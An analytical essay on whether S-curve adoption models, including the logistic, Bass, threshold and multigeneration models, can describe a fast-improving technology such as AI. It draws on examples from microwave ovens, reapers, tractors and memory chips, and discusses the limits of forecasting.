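# Can S-curve models of adoption describe a technology that spreads as fast as it improves?

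## What the claim says and what would count as failure

Sociologists, economists and marketing researchers who study diffusion, the spread of new products and practices through a population, keep finding the same pattern, the S-curve. The number of people using a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off near a ceiling, the largest number of users the technology reaches. Some people who write about artificial intelligence think this pattern will not hold for a technology that improves as quickly as AI does, but whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean.

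The spread of microwave ovens through American homes is a typical example. The shares below come from an official US table, *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*. The last column is the natural logarithm of owners divided by non-owners, which will be useful later.

| Year | Households with a microwave oven | Log of owners over non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 8% | −2.4 |
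| 1980 | 14% | −1.8 |
| 1982 | 21% | −1.3 |
| 1984 | 34% | −0.7 |
| 1987 | 61% | 0.4 |
| 1990 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 1993 | 84% | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 2001 | 86% | 1.8 |
| 2005 | 88% | 2.0 |

Ownership grew by about three percentage points a year up to 1982, by nine a year between 1984 and 1987, and by less than one a year after 1990.

### Invention, adoption and diffusion

Invention is the making of a new method or capability. Innovation, as Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, uses the word, is the first public use of a new product, process or practice. Adoption is the decision of one person or firm to start using it. Hall points out that nobody really chooses between adopting and not adopting: the choice at any moment is between adopting now and putting it off. Diffusion is what all those decisions add up to over time. (The same stages underlie the argument of Narayanan, in *AI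 as Normal Technology*, that AI's effects will take decades to unfold.)

Engineers also draw S-curves, but with performance on the vertical axis, such as a chip's speed or a test score. Performance rises slowly while a method is young, rises quickly once people understand it, and levels off as the method nears its limits. The performance and adoption curves need not move together, since a technology can keep gaining users after it stops improving or improve quickly while hardly anyone uses it.

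Popular versions of the claim about AI tend to conflate fast improvement with fast adoption. *The Traditional Technology Adoption Curve Doesn't Work for AI* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) contrasts the decades that medical imaging took to develop with AI improvement cycles as short as three to six months. Nearly all of those dates concern development, and the only figure for users is ChatGPT's 100 million within two months. The rest of the post is about employees who distrust AI tools and managers who wonder why staff are so slow to adopt them. This is evidence of fast improvement alongside slow adoption, nearly the opposite of what the title suggests.

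### The logistic and Bass equations

The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve, which comes from the equation

dF/dt = bF(1 − F).

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows. 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted, and the slope b is a constant that sets how fast adoption proceeds. While F is small, 1 − F is close to 1 and adoption grows almost exponentially at the rate b. Growth slows later because fewer non-adopters remain.

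The economist Zvi Griliches fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957 because it suited the data and was easy to handle statistically. David (2003) says in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Griliches offered no theory of why adoption should be logistic. Edwin Mansfield supplied one in 1961. Suppose people meet at random and adopters pass on the news. The chance that a meeting is between an adopter and a non-adopter is then proportional to F(1 − F), and b reflects how readily people adopt after hearing the news.

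Solving the equation gives ln[F/(1 − F)] = b(t − t₀), where t₀ is the date when half the eventual adopters have adopted. The log ratio therefore rises in a straight line, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/b years. If every household counts as a possible owner of a microwave oven, the log ratio for microwaves rises fairly steadily between 1978 and 1990, by about 0.31 a year, which implies about 14 years from 10% to 90%. After 1990 the rate drops sharply to about 0.04 a year. Some households evidently did not want a microwave, so the true ceiling was below 100%.

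Marketing researchers mostly use an equation that Frank Bass published in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F is again the share of the market that has adopted, and p + qF is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures the effect of everything other than earlier adopters, such as advertising. The coefficient q measures imitation, and its effect grows with F. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, give the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. At launch, the rate is 10% of non-owners per period. When half the market owns one, it is 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 30%.

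When p is zero, the Bass equation becomes the logistic, with q in place of b. When q is zero, the slow start disappears and growth is fastest on the first day. Lilien and colleagues mention blockbuster films as a case where outside influence outweighs imitation and sales fall from the opening onwards.

Neither equation has a term for the technology itself. The basic Bass model also assumes a fixed number of eventual buyers and treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision. People who say S-curve models fail for AI usually object to one of these simplifications.

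### Three strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that the rate of improvement sets the slope of the adoption curve. Each potential user waits until the technology is good or cheap enough for their own circumstances, and every improvement brings in the next group. David built a threshold model of this kind to explain the spread of the mechanical grain reaper in the American Midwest. Farmers with large acreages bought first. Smaller farms followed because relative costs had shifted and Cyrus McCormick had improved the machine, in a version patented in 1845, rather than because they had only just heard of it.

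In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes AI to Patel in similar terms. He sees one fast exponential in what the models can do and "another fast exponential that's downstream of that" in their spread through the economy, with lags for legal review, security checks and the like. Patel suspects that these lags are mostly an excuse for things the models cannot yet do, in which case adoption would follow capability even more closely.

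If the weak form of the claim is true, an S-curve can still describe adoption, but its slope can't be read as a measure of word of mouth.

In the middle form of the claim, the technology changes so much during its spread that neither the product nor the ceiling stays fixed. This is an old complaint. Hall notes that Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* is the standard text in the field, implicitly assumes that neither the new technology nor the one it replaces changes during diffusion. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg disputed both parts of that assumption, because users' experience shapes the new product and competition can spur late improvements in the old one, as happened with sailing ships in the nineteenth century. A count of adopters then combines people who adopted rather different things under one name.

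*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve with a fixed ceiling sets that ceiling too low for AI once new capabilities open up new uses. It proposes three overlapping logistic curves instead, one for each wave of AI. But their ceilings on the index (4.0, 3.5 and 2.5) add up to 10, which was also the single curve's fixed ceiling. Splitting the curve into waves does not by itself let the total ceiling move, because someone still has to specify how high the later waves will go before they happen.

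The strong form holds that the technology speeds up both its own improvement and its own adoption, so that growth outruns any S-curve. Better versions might shorten the generation time, which is the wait for the next version, by helping to produce it. They might also clear obstacles to their own use. In a small example from Amodei, a model can rewrite the old software that hinders its installation, though a person still has to tell it to. In the same interview, Amodei rejects the extreme version of this view, caricaturing it as Dyson spheres around the sun within nanoseconds of AI learning to improve itself.

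If adoption means the share of households or firms that use a technology at all, it has to level off, because a share cannot pass 100%. The strong form of the claim can therefore only be about a quantity with more room to grow, such as the amount of work people do with AI or the money they spend on it. Anthropic's revenue is the sort of series the claim's supporters have in mind. By Amodei's account, it went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Amodei expects even this curve to bend, because the size of the economy limits it. The dispute is therefore over how high the ceiling is and whether it rises as the technology improves.

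### Three tests

"The model fails" can mean that it gets the shape of the curve wrong, that its forecasts are wrong, or that it misidentifies what drives adoption. A model can have any one of these faults without the others.

The shape test is whether a model produces the path that adoption actually takes, and it is easy to pass. Hall explains that an S-curve appears if people differ in how much they gain from a technology whose cost stays level or falls, and also if everyone is alike but news of the technology takes time to spread. The weak form of the claim passes even more easily. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, writes a model driven by outside change as F(θ(t)), where θ is the state of the technology at time t and F is here the share of people whose requirements it meets. Any rising curve fits that formula for some choice of F and θ. A good fit between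 improvement and adoption is therefore nearly worthless as evidence unless someone measures the improvement separately.

Contagion models, in which people adopt after hearing from earlier adopters, are easier to refute. Young proves that under contagion the percentage growth rate of adopters falls from the start, however much people differ in their susceptibility. A long run of steady or rising percentage growth would therefore count against contagion. It would not establish the strong form, because Young also finds that adoption can start out growing faster than exponentially in models where people wait for enough evidence from earlier users.

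The forecast test is whether parameters fitted early still predict later adoption. S-curves do badly on it, even for technologies nobody would call fast-moving. Two logistic curves fitted to the microwave oven data up to 1984, with ceilings of 100% and 60%, both pass exactly through the 1978 and 1984 figures and miss the years between by less than three percentage points. For 1990 they give 75% and 55%, but the real figure was 79%. For 2005 they give almost 100% and 60%, but the real figure was 88%.

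Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about what will eventually slow growth. They construct a family of S-curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their ceilings. No number of perfect measurements taken before that point would be enough to determine a curve's ceiling.

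*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) shows that even if the Bass model is exactly right, when adoption is driven mainly by imitation, no unbiased method can estimate the eventual number of adopters, N, until roughly N to the power two-thirds have adopted. For a market of a million, that is 10,000 people, or 1%. Because growth at that stage is exponential, reaching 10,000 takes about two-thirds of the time needed to reach the peak of new adoption. The imitation rate is much easier to estimate. Forecasters can also avoid the limit if they have outside knowledge of the market's size, and Lilien and colleagues advise them to estimate it from something like a survey of purchase intentions.

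That bound is a best case, and practice is often worse. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) reports that logistic estimates for home solar panels settled only after installations had peaked. There may be no simple correction either. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and advises favouring the highest available ceiling, but the error in the solar data ran in the opposite direction from the one an earlier study had found.

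To support the middle form of the claim, errors in early forecasts of AI use would have to be larger than usual, or their direction would have to follow the improvement. A bad forecast alone would not show that fast improvement had made the model fail, since early forecasts go wrong anyway.

A model passes the cause test if the mechanism it assumes is the one that actually drives adoption. David shows that the shape of the curve is little help in judging this. Mansfield's word-of-mouth model produces a logistic curve, but so does a threshold model in which every buyer is fully informed and the threshold for adoption falls at a steady rate. A market where firms with the cheaper new method reinvest their profits and outgrow the rest also produces one. In aggregate data, most such models are, in David's phrase, "observationally equivalent".

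Threshold and contagion models give different forecasts when the rate of improvement changes. If improvement stops, adoption also stops in a simple threshold model, because nobody new finds the technology worth having, but in a contagion model it continues to the ceiling. As long as improvement is steady, a forecaster who believes in contagion can fit b to a market that runs on thresholds and predict it well for years. A model with the right mechanism can also forecast badly. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak that spread by contagion and fitted logistic curves to it as it progressed. Until the outbreak passed its turning point, the fits kept placing that point close to the day of the forecast.

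## Derivations in which improvement sets the slope of the S-curve

The simplest derivation of the weak form of the claim, that improvement sets the slope, comes from a model of farm machinery. Obed Hussey sold his first reaping machine in 1833, and *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead, 1975) asks why reapers then took almost twenty years to become popular. Cyrus McCormick sold two in 1840, 29 in 1843 and, together with two brothers, more than 5,000 in 1859, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016). David argued that adoption was slow because the machine did not yet pay on most farms. If adoption had worked by contagion, the delay would mean that news of the machine travelled slowly.

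### The reaper and the falling threshold

A reaper cost its owner about the same each year whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, but it saved more in wages with every acre, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (Pomfret, 1974) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of that acreage. Six men with cradles (scythes with a frame to catch the grain) cut about 12 acres in a day. Two men with an early reaper could do the same work, which saved a third of a day's labour per acre, or 50 cents at a wage of $1.50 a day. The machine cost about $130. If it lasted ten years and interest was 6% a year, it cost about $21 a year to own and paid for itself on farms with more than about 42 acres of grain.

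In 1861 the Canadian manufacturer Massey began producing a reaper that raked the cut grain by itself and needed only one man. Massey's 1862 catalogue listed it at $130, the same price as the older type. On the same assumptions, the break-even acreage drops from 42 to 33. The quality-adjusted price had fallen, so farms with 33 to 42 acres of grain now had a reason to buy.

To turn this into an adoption curve, let z be the number of acres of grain on a farm and z* the break-even acreage. Farms with z above z* adopt. If F(z*) is the share of farms below the threshold, the share that adopts is

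D = 1 − F(z*).

The shape of the curve depends on how farm sizes vary. Suppose they follow a log-logistic distribution, which has many small farms and a long tail of large ones. The share of farms above the threshold is then

D = 1/[1 + (z*/M)ᵏ],

where M is the median acreage and k measures how alike the farms are. When k is large, most farms are close to the median. Dividing the share of adopters by the share of non-adopters gives (M/z*)ᵏ.

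Now let the threshold fall at a steady rate λ from its starting value z₀, so that z* = z₀e^(−λt). Taking logs gives

ln[D/(1 − D)] = kλt − k ln(z₀/M).

The log ratio rises linearly with time, so adoption follows a logistic curve with slope kλ. Half the farms have adopted when the threshold reaches the median farm size. The threshold passes most farms within a few years if they are similar in size, but takes far longer to get from the largest to the smallest if their sizes vary widely.

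Adoption can therefore be slow even when a technology improves fast and nobody is ignorant or hesitant. David says quality-adjusted prices of computer and communications equipment were falling by about 15% a year, and he combines this rate with k values of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Adoption then takes about 49, 33 or 24 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Griliches and Mansfield expected a steeper slope where an innovation was more profitable. In the threshold model, the slope contains no measure of profitability and depends only on how fast the threshold falls and how similar the adopters are. If every farm's acreage also grows at a rate μ, the slope becomes k(λ + μ), and no one could separate the effect of better machines from that of bigger farms using the adoption curve alone.

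### How well the reaper fits

*The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret, 1976) tested the model with the whole distribution of farm sizes, whereas David had compared the threshold only with the average farm. The model reproduced the S-shaped spread of reapers in Ontario between 1850 and 1870. Improvements in design accounted for most of the spread, followed by larger grain acreages and then by changes in wages and machine prices. The model produced the S-shape only with a lopsided distribution of farm sizes.

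This supports the weak form of the claim, although the census supplied figures only for 1850, 1860 and 1870, and many curves will pass close to three points. The predicted number of reapers also depended on a 6% interest rate for which Pomfret had no Canadian evidence. A 5% rate would have pushed the 1870 estimate above the census count.

The threshold for the American Midwest is in doubt. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, found that more realistic values for two of David's inputs roughly double it. In the log-logistic model, doubling the threshold throughout delays adoption but doesn't change the slope, so this objection weakens the predicted dates more than the mechanism. A more serious objection is that farmers shared reapers. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers, along with local markets and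 cooperative arrangements for reaping. A farmer with 20 acres could buy a machine and cut the neighbours' grain too, in which case the acreage of one farm no longer determines who adopts. Pomfret found no sign of sharing in Ontario, where farms that might have shared a machine were seldom next to each other.

It is also unsettled how much of the fall in the Midwestern threshold came from improvements to the reaper. David's original account attributed the fall mainly to wages rising relative to reaper prices as railway building drew workers away. Olmstead objected that this left out decades of engineering that turned a crude, unreliable prototype into a fairly refined machine. David's later retelling does include an improved design.

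American farmers' switch to tractors between 1910 and 1960 raises the same problem. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri explain why the switch was slow without assuming that farmers delayed or lacked information. Tractors kept improving, but higher wages mattered more, because horses needed more labour and higher wages made them less profitable relative to tractors. Stokey (2018) adds that the quality-adjusted price of tractors fell sharply early on, but this did not bring wide adoption. The λ in David's slope is the speed at which the threshold falls, and the technology's improvement is only one of the things that can lower the threshold.

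### Buyers who mix the old and the new

A farmer either owns a reaper or does not, but many buyers use an old and a new product side by side and gradually change the mix. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, derive an adoption curve for such buyers. (This is Rajesh Narayanan, not the author of *AI as Normal Technology*.)

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. If the new product becomes 1% cheaper relative to the old one, the ratio of new to old purchases rises by about σ%. When σ is 2, halving the relative price quadruples the ratio. When σ is very large, nearly everyone switches as soon as the new product becomes the better deal.

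Let S be the new product's share of all units bought and p its quality-adjusted price, with the price of the old product fixed at 1. If σ is constant, a buyer who gets the most from a fixed budget chooses

S/(1 − S) = [α/((1 − α)p)]^σ,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much the buyer likes the new product for its own sake. Now let the price fall exponentially from B at the improvement rate m, so that p = Be^(−mt). Taking logs gives

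ln[S/(1 − S)] = σmt − σ ln K, with K = B(1 − α)/α.

This is again a logistic curve, with slope σm. The new product reaches half the market at time (ln K)/m, whatever the value of σ. A higher σ, meaning readier substitution, makes the curve steeper around that date.

This is the threshold model's equation with different names for the constants. People who each switch completely, but at different prices, can produce the same total as identical people who each switch a little at a time. Market totals therefore cannot show whether more people are using a technology or the same people are using it more.

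Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/(σm) years. If σ is 2 and the price halves every two years, m is about 0.35 and the rise takes 6.3 years. If the price halves every six months instead, the rise takes 1.6 years. The value of 2 is only illustrative, since Narayanan and Pace do not estimate σ for any product.

These figures are for units. The new product's share of spending grows more slowly, because each unit gets cheaper as more people buy it. That share follows a logistic curve with the smaller slope (σ − 1)m. If σ is 2 and the price halves every two years, the spending share takes 12.7 years to rise as far as the unit share does in 6.3. If σ is 1, the spending share never changes. A company's revenue can therefore badly understate how fast people are adopting its product.

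### Prices that fall as production accumulates

So far the price has followed the calendar, whatever buyers do. For many products it seems to depend on experience. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made lowers the price by the same percentage. In symbols, p = BX^(−s), where X is cumulative production and s measures how quickly manufacturers learn. Putting this price into the share equation gives

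ln[S/(1 − S)] = σs ln X − σ ln K.

Adoption now reinforces itself, because sales add to cumulative production X, which lowers the price and brings more sales. The log ratio rises linearly with the logarithm of X, so the share is a log-logistic function of X.

Narayanan and Pace do not work out how X grows over time. If it grows exponentially, the price falls exponentially and adoption again follows a logistic curve. But once a product has most of a fixed-size market, its makers cannot keep doubling their cumulative output at regular intervals. Suppose the price falls by 20% with each doubling, σ is 2, and total annual unit sales of the old and new products stay constant. Solving the equation shows that the new product's share takes about 12 times as long to rise from 50% to 90% as from 10% to 50%. The curve is still an S, but its upper tail is very long, so a symmetrical logistic fitted to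 its first half would forecast saturation far too early.

Feedback between use and improvement doesn't always keep adoption going. David describes a version of the threshold model, developed with Olsen, in which firms buy durable machines and the machines' makers learn from producing them. In some cases adoption starts but stops before it reaches the whole industry, because the makers have not learned enough from the latest sales to lower the price to what the next group would pay, and without new sales they learn nothing more. In other cases adoption never starts, even though it would have sustained itself after a push from outside the market.

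### An AI example

Narayanan and Pace also apply their equation to competition between AI and human workers. The human product has a constant quality-adjusted price of 1. The AI product has a constant price in dollars, but its quality improves as developers train it with more computing power, C.

Developers measure a language model's progress by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. As computing, C, increases, the part of the loss that more computing can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−δ). Narayanan and Pace assume that the quality-adjusted price is proportional to this part of the loss raised to a power γ, which differs between tasks. The price then falls in proportion to C^(−δγ), and the log ratio of AI to human output rises by σδγ for each unit increase in ln C. AI gains share fastest where its work is a close substitute for human work (high σ), where loss falls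 quickly with computing (high δ), and where a small fall in loss makes the product much better (high γ).

Narayanan and Pace suggest 0.05 for δ and 0.10 for δγ, based on 16 points read from a graph that Meta published for its Llama 3.1 models, and they cite training compute that grows about fourfold a year. With σ at 2, those figures give a slope of 0.28, so adoption takes about 16 years to go from 10% to 90%. That seems slow for a technology whose inputs quadruple every year, but the 0.10 deserves little weight because it comes from a gain of about ten percentage points on a test for each tenfold increase in compute, and a gain in test scores is not a fall in price. Narayanan and Pace offer the number only to give an idea of possible magnitudes.

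Their evidence that γ differs between tasks is more useful. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, AI rose from about 8% of human performance at the start of 2021 to about 96% at the end of 2022. On a standard image-recognition test, it rose from 90% in 2012 to 105% in 2023. They also mention a Swedish publisher, Lind & Co, that in 2024 limited its use of machine translation to genres such as crime and romance, while more complicated literary work still seemed beyond AI. Genre matters here as farm size did for the reaper. AI has no single improvement rate that would give the slope of adoption in every use.

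In a second version of the model, σ itself rises with computing, because a better AI system can more easily stand in for a person. If the price falls exponentially at the same time, the log ratio includes a term in t² and bends upwards. Narayanan and Pace calculate that AI would reach half of a market between 1.55 and 43 years from now, depending on the inputs. They chose those inputs to illustrate the equation, not to forecast adoption.

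### Improvement that keeps speeding up

People who think AI will break the S-curve often expect its improvement to accelerate. Suppose σ is still 2, the new product starts with 1% of the market, and the price halves in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a similar pattern for machines that improve themselves. The last column of the table shows the forecast from a logistic curve fitted to the first two years.

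| Price halvings so far | Years elapsed | Actual share | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 72% | 12% |
| 5 | 3.875 | 91% | 13% |

The share goes from 10% to 90% in about 1.1 years. The price halves at ever shorter intervals and would reach zero by the end of the fourth year, but the share still cannot pass 100%. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, so the weak form of the claim is compatible with an S-curve even under this extreme assumption.

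An S-curve fitted to early data can underestimate or overestimate later adoption. Early on, the log ratio rises by 0.69 a year. A forecaster who assumes that slope is constant expects the product to reach half the market after 6.6 years, but it does so after about 3.6. If the price instead stopped falling after two years, the share would stay at 4% while the fitted curve continued towards 100%.

In both cases, the log ratio is always σA plus a constant, where A = ln(p₀/p) is the improvement accumulated since the start and p₀ is the starting price. Adoption is therefore logistic in accumulated improvement, but it is logistic in calendar time only when improvement is steady. A forecaster with separate data on quality-adjusted prices could estimate σ by plotting the log ratio against the log of price instead of the date. That would remove one source of error, but the forecaster would still have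 to predict how fast the technology will improve.

The strong form of the claim is about how much of the new product people buy, and that amount has no ceiling in these equations. Once the product takes nearly all of a fixed budget, the budget buys twice as much each time the price halves.

### Delay after break-even

Both derivations assume that everyone adopts the technology as soon as it pays. A farm that crosses the threshold gets a reaper immediately, and a buyer adjusts the mix of old and new products at once whenever prices change. Real adoption takes longer because users have to hear about the technology, find the money, install it and often change how they work.

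If everyone took two years to adopt a technology after it became worthwhile for them, the curve would move two years to the right and keep its slope. Uneven delays flatten the curve. If a technology improved so quickly that it became worthwhile for everyone on the same day, and a fifth of the people still without it adopted each year, going from 10% to 90% adoption would take about ten years. Further improvement would shorten that time only if it also made adoption easier.

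Narayanan and Pace treat obstacles such as existing contracts and the cost of finding information as reasons for a low σ, at least in the short run. But a low σ and a delay have different consequences. Buyers with a low σ are content with their present mix and will change it only if the price falls further, whereas delayed buyers already want to change and will carry on doing so even if the technology never improves again. One of their examples is the US tax agency, which was not going to process all its paper documents digitally until the 2026 filing season, long after good image-recognition software became available. Because the agency had a date for the switch, it seems more likely that it was delayed than that it preferred paper.

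Some of the waiting may be deliberate, because buyers expect a better version soon, a possibility David and Olsen's model allows for. Either kind of delay weakens the link between the improvement rate and the slope. If an adoption curve is much flatter than σm, users may differ more than the forecaster thought, or many people for whom the technology is already worth adopting may not have adopted it yet.

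## Contagion models, moving ceilings and successive product generations

In contagion models, people who would already benefit from a technology still wait to adopt it until they hear about it from others or see others using it. In the basic Bass equation, the length of that wait depends on p and q, and the technology never changes. Researchers have since added falling prices, growing benefits and new versions, and in some of the resulting models adoption does not level off.

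### Falling prices in the Bass equation

Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added price and advertising by multiplying the whole adoption rate by a term x(t):

dF/dt = x(t)(p + qF)(1 − F).

If only the price changes, Lilien and colleagues write x as 1 plus a coefficient α times the percentage change in price. The coefficient must be negative for a price cut to speed up adoption. If α is −2 and the price falls at a rate of 20% a year, x is 1.4, so people who have not yet adopted do so at 1.4 times the usual rate.

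If the price falls by a steady percentage, x stays constant. The equation is then the ordinary Bass equation with 1.4p and 1.4q in place of p and q, so adoption follows the same curve 1.4 times as fast. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak in new adoption at ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, that is about 6.2 years, and the steady price fall brings it forward to 4.4 years.

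This is how the ordinary Bass model can fit well without any price data. A forecaster who ignored the price in this example would estimate q at 0.53 instead of 0.38 and mistake the effect of the falling price for unusually strong word of mouth. The weak form of the claim, that improvement sets the slope, can therefore be partly true even in a market where adoption spreads by contagion.

An accelerating fall does change the shape. Let B(t) be the Bass curve with a constant price, a the size of α without its minus sign, and A the accumulated improvement, ln(P₀/P), where P is the price and P₀ the starting price. Solving the equation gives

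F(t) = B(t + aA).

Improvement has the same effect on adoption as extra time on the market. Suppose the price halves in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, with a = 2 and the same p and q. Adoption reaches 18% after two years and 86% after just under four. A forecaster who expected the price to keep halving every two years would have predicted 50% by then. If improvement accelerates enough, the percentage growth rate of adopters can even rise, which is evidence against contagion under Young's test.

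The model has two weaknesses for a technology that improves a great deal. First, it responds to changes in price but not to the price level. If the price drops by 90% and then stays there, x returns to 1 and the lower price no longer speeds up adoption among the remaining non-adopters. *Pricing Problems in Adoption of New Technologies* (2025) instead lets price act through a logistic function derived from individual buyers' choices. Second, price cuts bring adoption to its ceiling sooner but never raise the ceiling.

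### Networks and a gain that keeps growing

The Bass equation assumes that anyone can influence anyone. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, studied people who respond only to their own contacts and asked how large the gain from an innovation must be for it to spread quickly regardless of the network's structure.

In the model, two contacts each get a payoff of 1 if both use the old technology, 1 + α if both use the new one, and nothing if they use different ones. (This α is the gain from the innovation and is unrelated to the price coefficient.) From time to time each person reconsiders and usually picks the option with the higher payoff, given what their contacts use. Sometimes they pick the other one by mistake, as an experiment or for some private reason. The initial error rate, ε, is the chance that someone adopts the new technology when none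 of their contacts have.

Without such errors nobody would go first. When they are rare, a moderately better technology can take a very long time to spread, and in some random networks the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of people. Kreindler and Young prove that if the gain exceeds 83% and the initial error rate is at least 5%, the expected time until half the population has adopted has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the network's size or structure. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) extended the result to directed networks, where one person can watch another without being watched in return.

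Kreindler and Young keep the gain fixed. To see what happens when it grows, take the simplest case, in which everyone responds to the whole population and the initial error rate is 5%. Their choice formula then gives these resting points for adoption that starts from zero:

| Gain over the old technology | Share of people using the new one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 75% | 99% |

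The lower resting point disappears at a gain of about 74%. A technology that improves smoothly could therefore stay at around 10% of the population for years and then spread widely. An S-curve fitted during the plateau would put the ceiling near 10%, and the error would come from improvement, as the middle form of the claim requires.

Improvement beyond that point helps less. With an error rate of 5% and a gain of 200%, the expected wait is at most 55 reconsiderations per person, which is about a year if people reconsider weekly and 55 years if they reconsider annually. No gain can bring this upper limit below 40, because the first adopters still have to appear by chance. The limit applies to the worst network, and actual adoption may be much faster, but half a population cannot adopt before half its members have reconsidered.

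The sudden takeover also depends on people needing their contacts to use the same product, as they do with a messaging system. Someone who uses AI to draft letters benefits even if nobody else uses it.

### Successive generations

Many technologies improve through separate versions, each with its own launch. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, gave each version its own Bass curve and let the newer one take users from the older. For two generations, with the second launched τ years after the first, Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, write the model as

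N₁(t) = m₁F₁(t)[1 − F₂(t − τ)]

N₂(t) = [m₂ + m₁F₁(t)]F₂(t − τ).

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people using each generation, and m₁ is the market for the first. The second generation brings in a further m₂ people who would never have bought the first. F₂ is zero until the second generation goes on sale, then rises as that generation takes a growing share of both the first generation's users and the new market.

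Adding the two equations gives a simpler result:

N₁ + N₂ = m₁F₁(t) + m₂F₂(t − τ).

Users who upgrade do not change the total across generations. If the second generation only replaces the first, m₂ is zero and the total follows the first generation's S-curve. Fast replacement alone is therefore no reason to expect an unusual adoption curve, because the curve depends on how many people, or how much work, each version adds.

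Norton and Bass first applied their model to computer memory chips. They estimated it on part of the data and used it to project later shipments, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to a finished series. The later paper *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates people who upgrade from people who skip a generation, using the same set of parameters, and reports better fits and forecasts overall than the original model.

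A more serious problem is the assumption that p and q stay the same from one generation to the next. According to Michalakelis and colleagues, Islam and Meade tested this on mobile phones in several European countries and on IBM mainframes, and rejected it in most cases. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) describes other research that found constant growth parameters across generations. One study of 12 product categories found that later generations took off sooner but then grew at the same rate, and attributed the earlier take-off to the passage of time rather than to the change of generation. If that holds generally, releasing versions more often would not by itself make each one spread faster.

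### A new version every year

New adoption of a product with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 peaks after 6.2 years, when 46% of the market has the product. If a new version came out every year, six successors would be on sale by then.

How soon each version disappears depends on how people upgrade. A company that runs its software on its own servers can move every user to the new version on the day it comes out. The first version would then vanish after one year, having reached only 3.6% of its market. If users discovered each version through the same slow contagion as the first, the first version would keep gaining users until about year seven, when it would still have more than half of all users. That is implausible for software that updates itself, so the Norton–Bass model with the same p and q for every version describes yearly releases poorly.

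It is more plausible for memory chips. Tezzaron's *DRAM Pricing*, a 2002 white paper from a chip company, says that a new generation appeared every two or three years and took about six years to peak. Two or three generations were therefore usually growing at once. Old generations settled into niche markets, although the model implies that they should die out.

The interval between generations is also partly a business decision. Mahajan and Muller (1996), in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, applied a related model to four generations of IBM mainframes, from vacuum tubes through transistors to the 360 and 370 families. The model described their growth well and implied that a firm should launch a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, when the previous one has matured, depending on factors such as profit margins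 and the size of each market. By this rule, IBM launched both the 360 and the 370 too late.

This means that τ is not a pure measure of technical progress. A firm might hold back a better product that is ready because the current one is still finding buyers, so adoption can affect how quickly customers see improvements. There is also some evidence that the timing of new generations affects adoption. Pae and Lehmann, as summarised by Michalakelis and colleagues, found that a longer gap between generations was associated with slower initial adoption of the later one, followed by faster growth.

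### Ceilings that move

Under the middle form of the claim, the ceiling rises as the technology improves. Marketing researchers have allowed for this in several ways. Lilien and colleagues mention models in which the number of eventual buyers depends on price, or on how unsure people are about the technology's performance. *Forecasting* describes a model by Guseo and Guidolin in which the ceiling depends on how far knowledge of the product has spread.

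Michalakelis and colleagues make the ceiling depend on the next generation, treating second- and third-generation mobile phones as two stages of one process. A forecaster starts with an ordinary S-curve, then estimates the new generation's parameters once it is on sale and revises the ceiling. The researchers report quite accurate estimates and forecasts for several European countries. But the ceiling is revised only after the new generation goes on sale, so the method offers little help in predicting the new ceiling before then.

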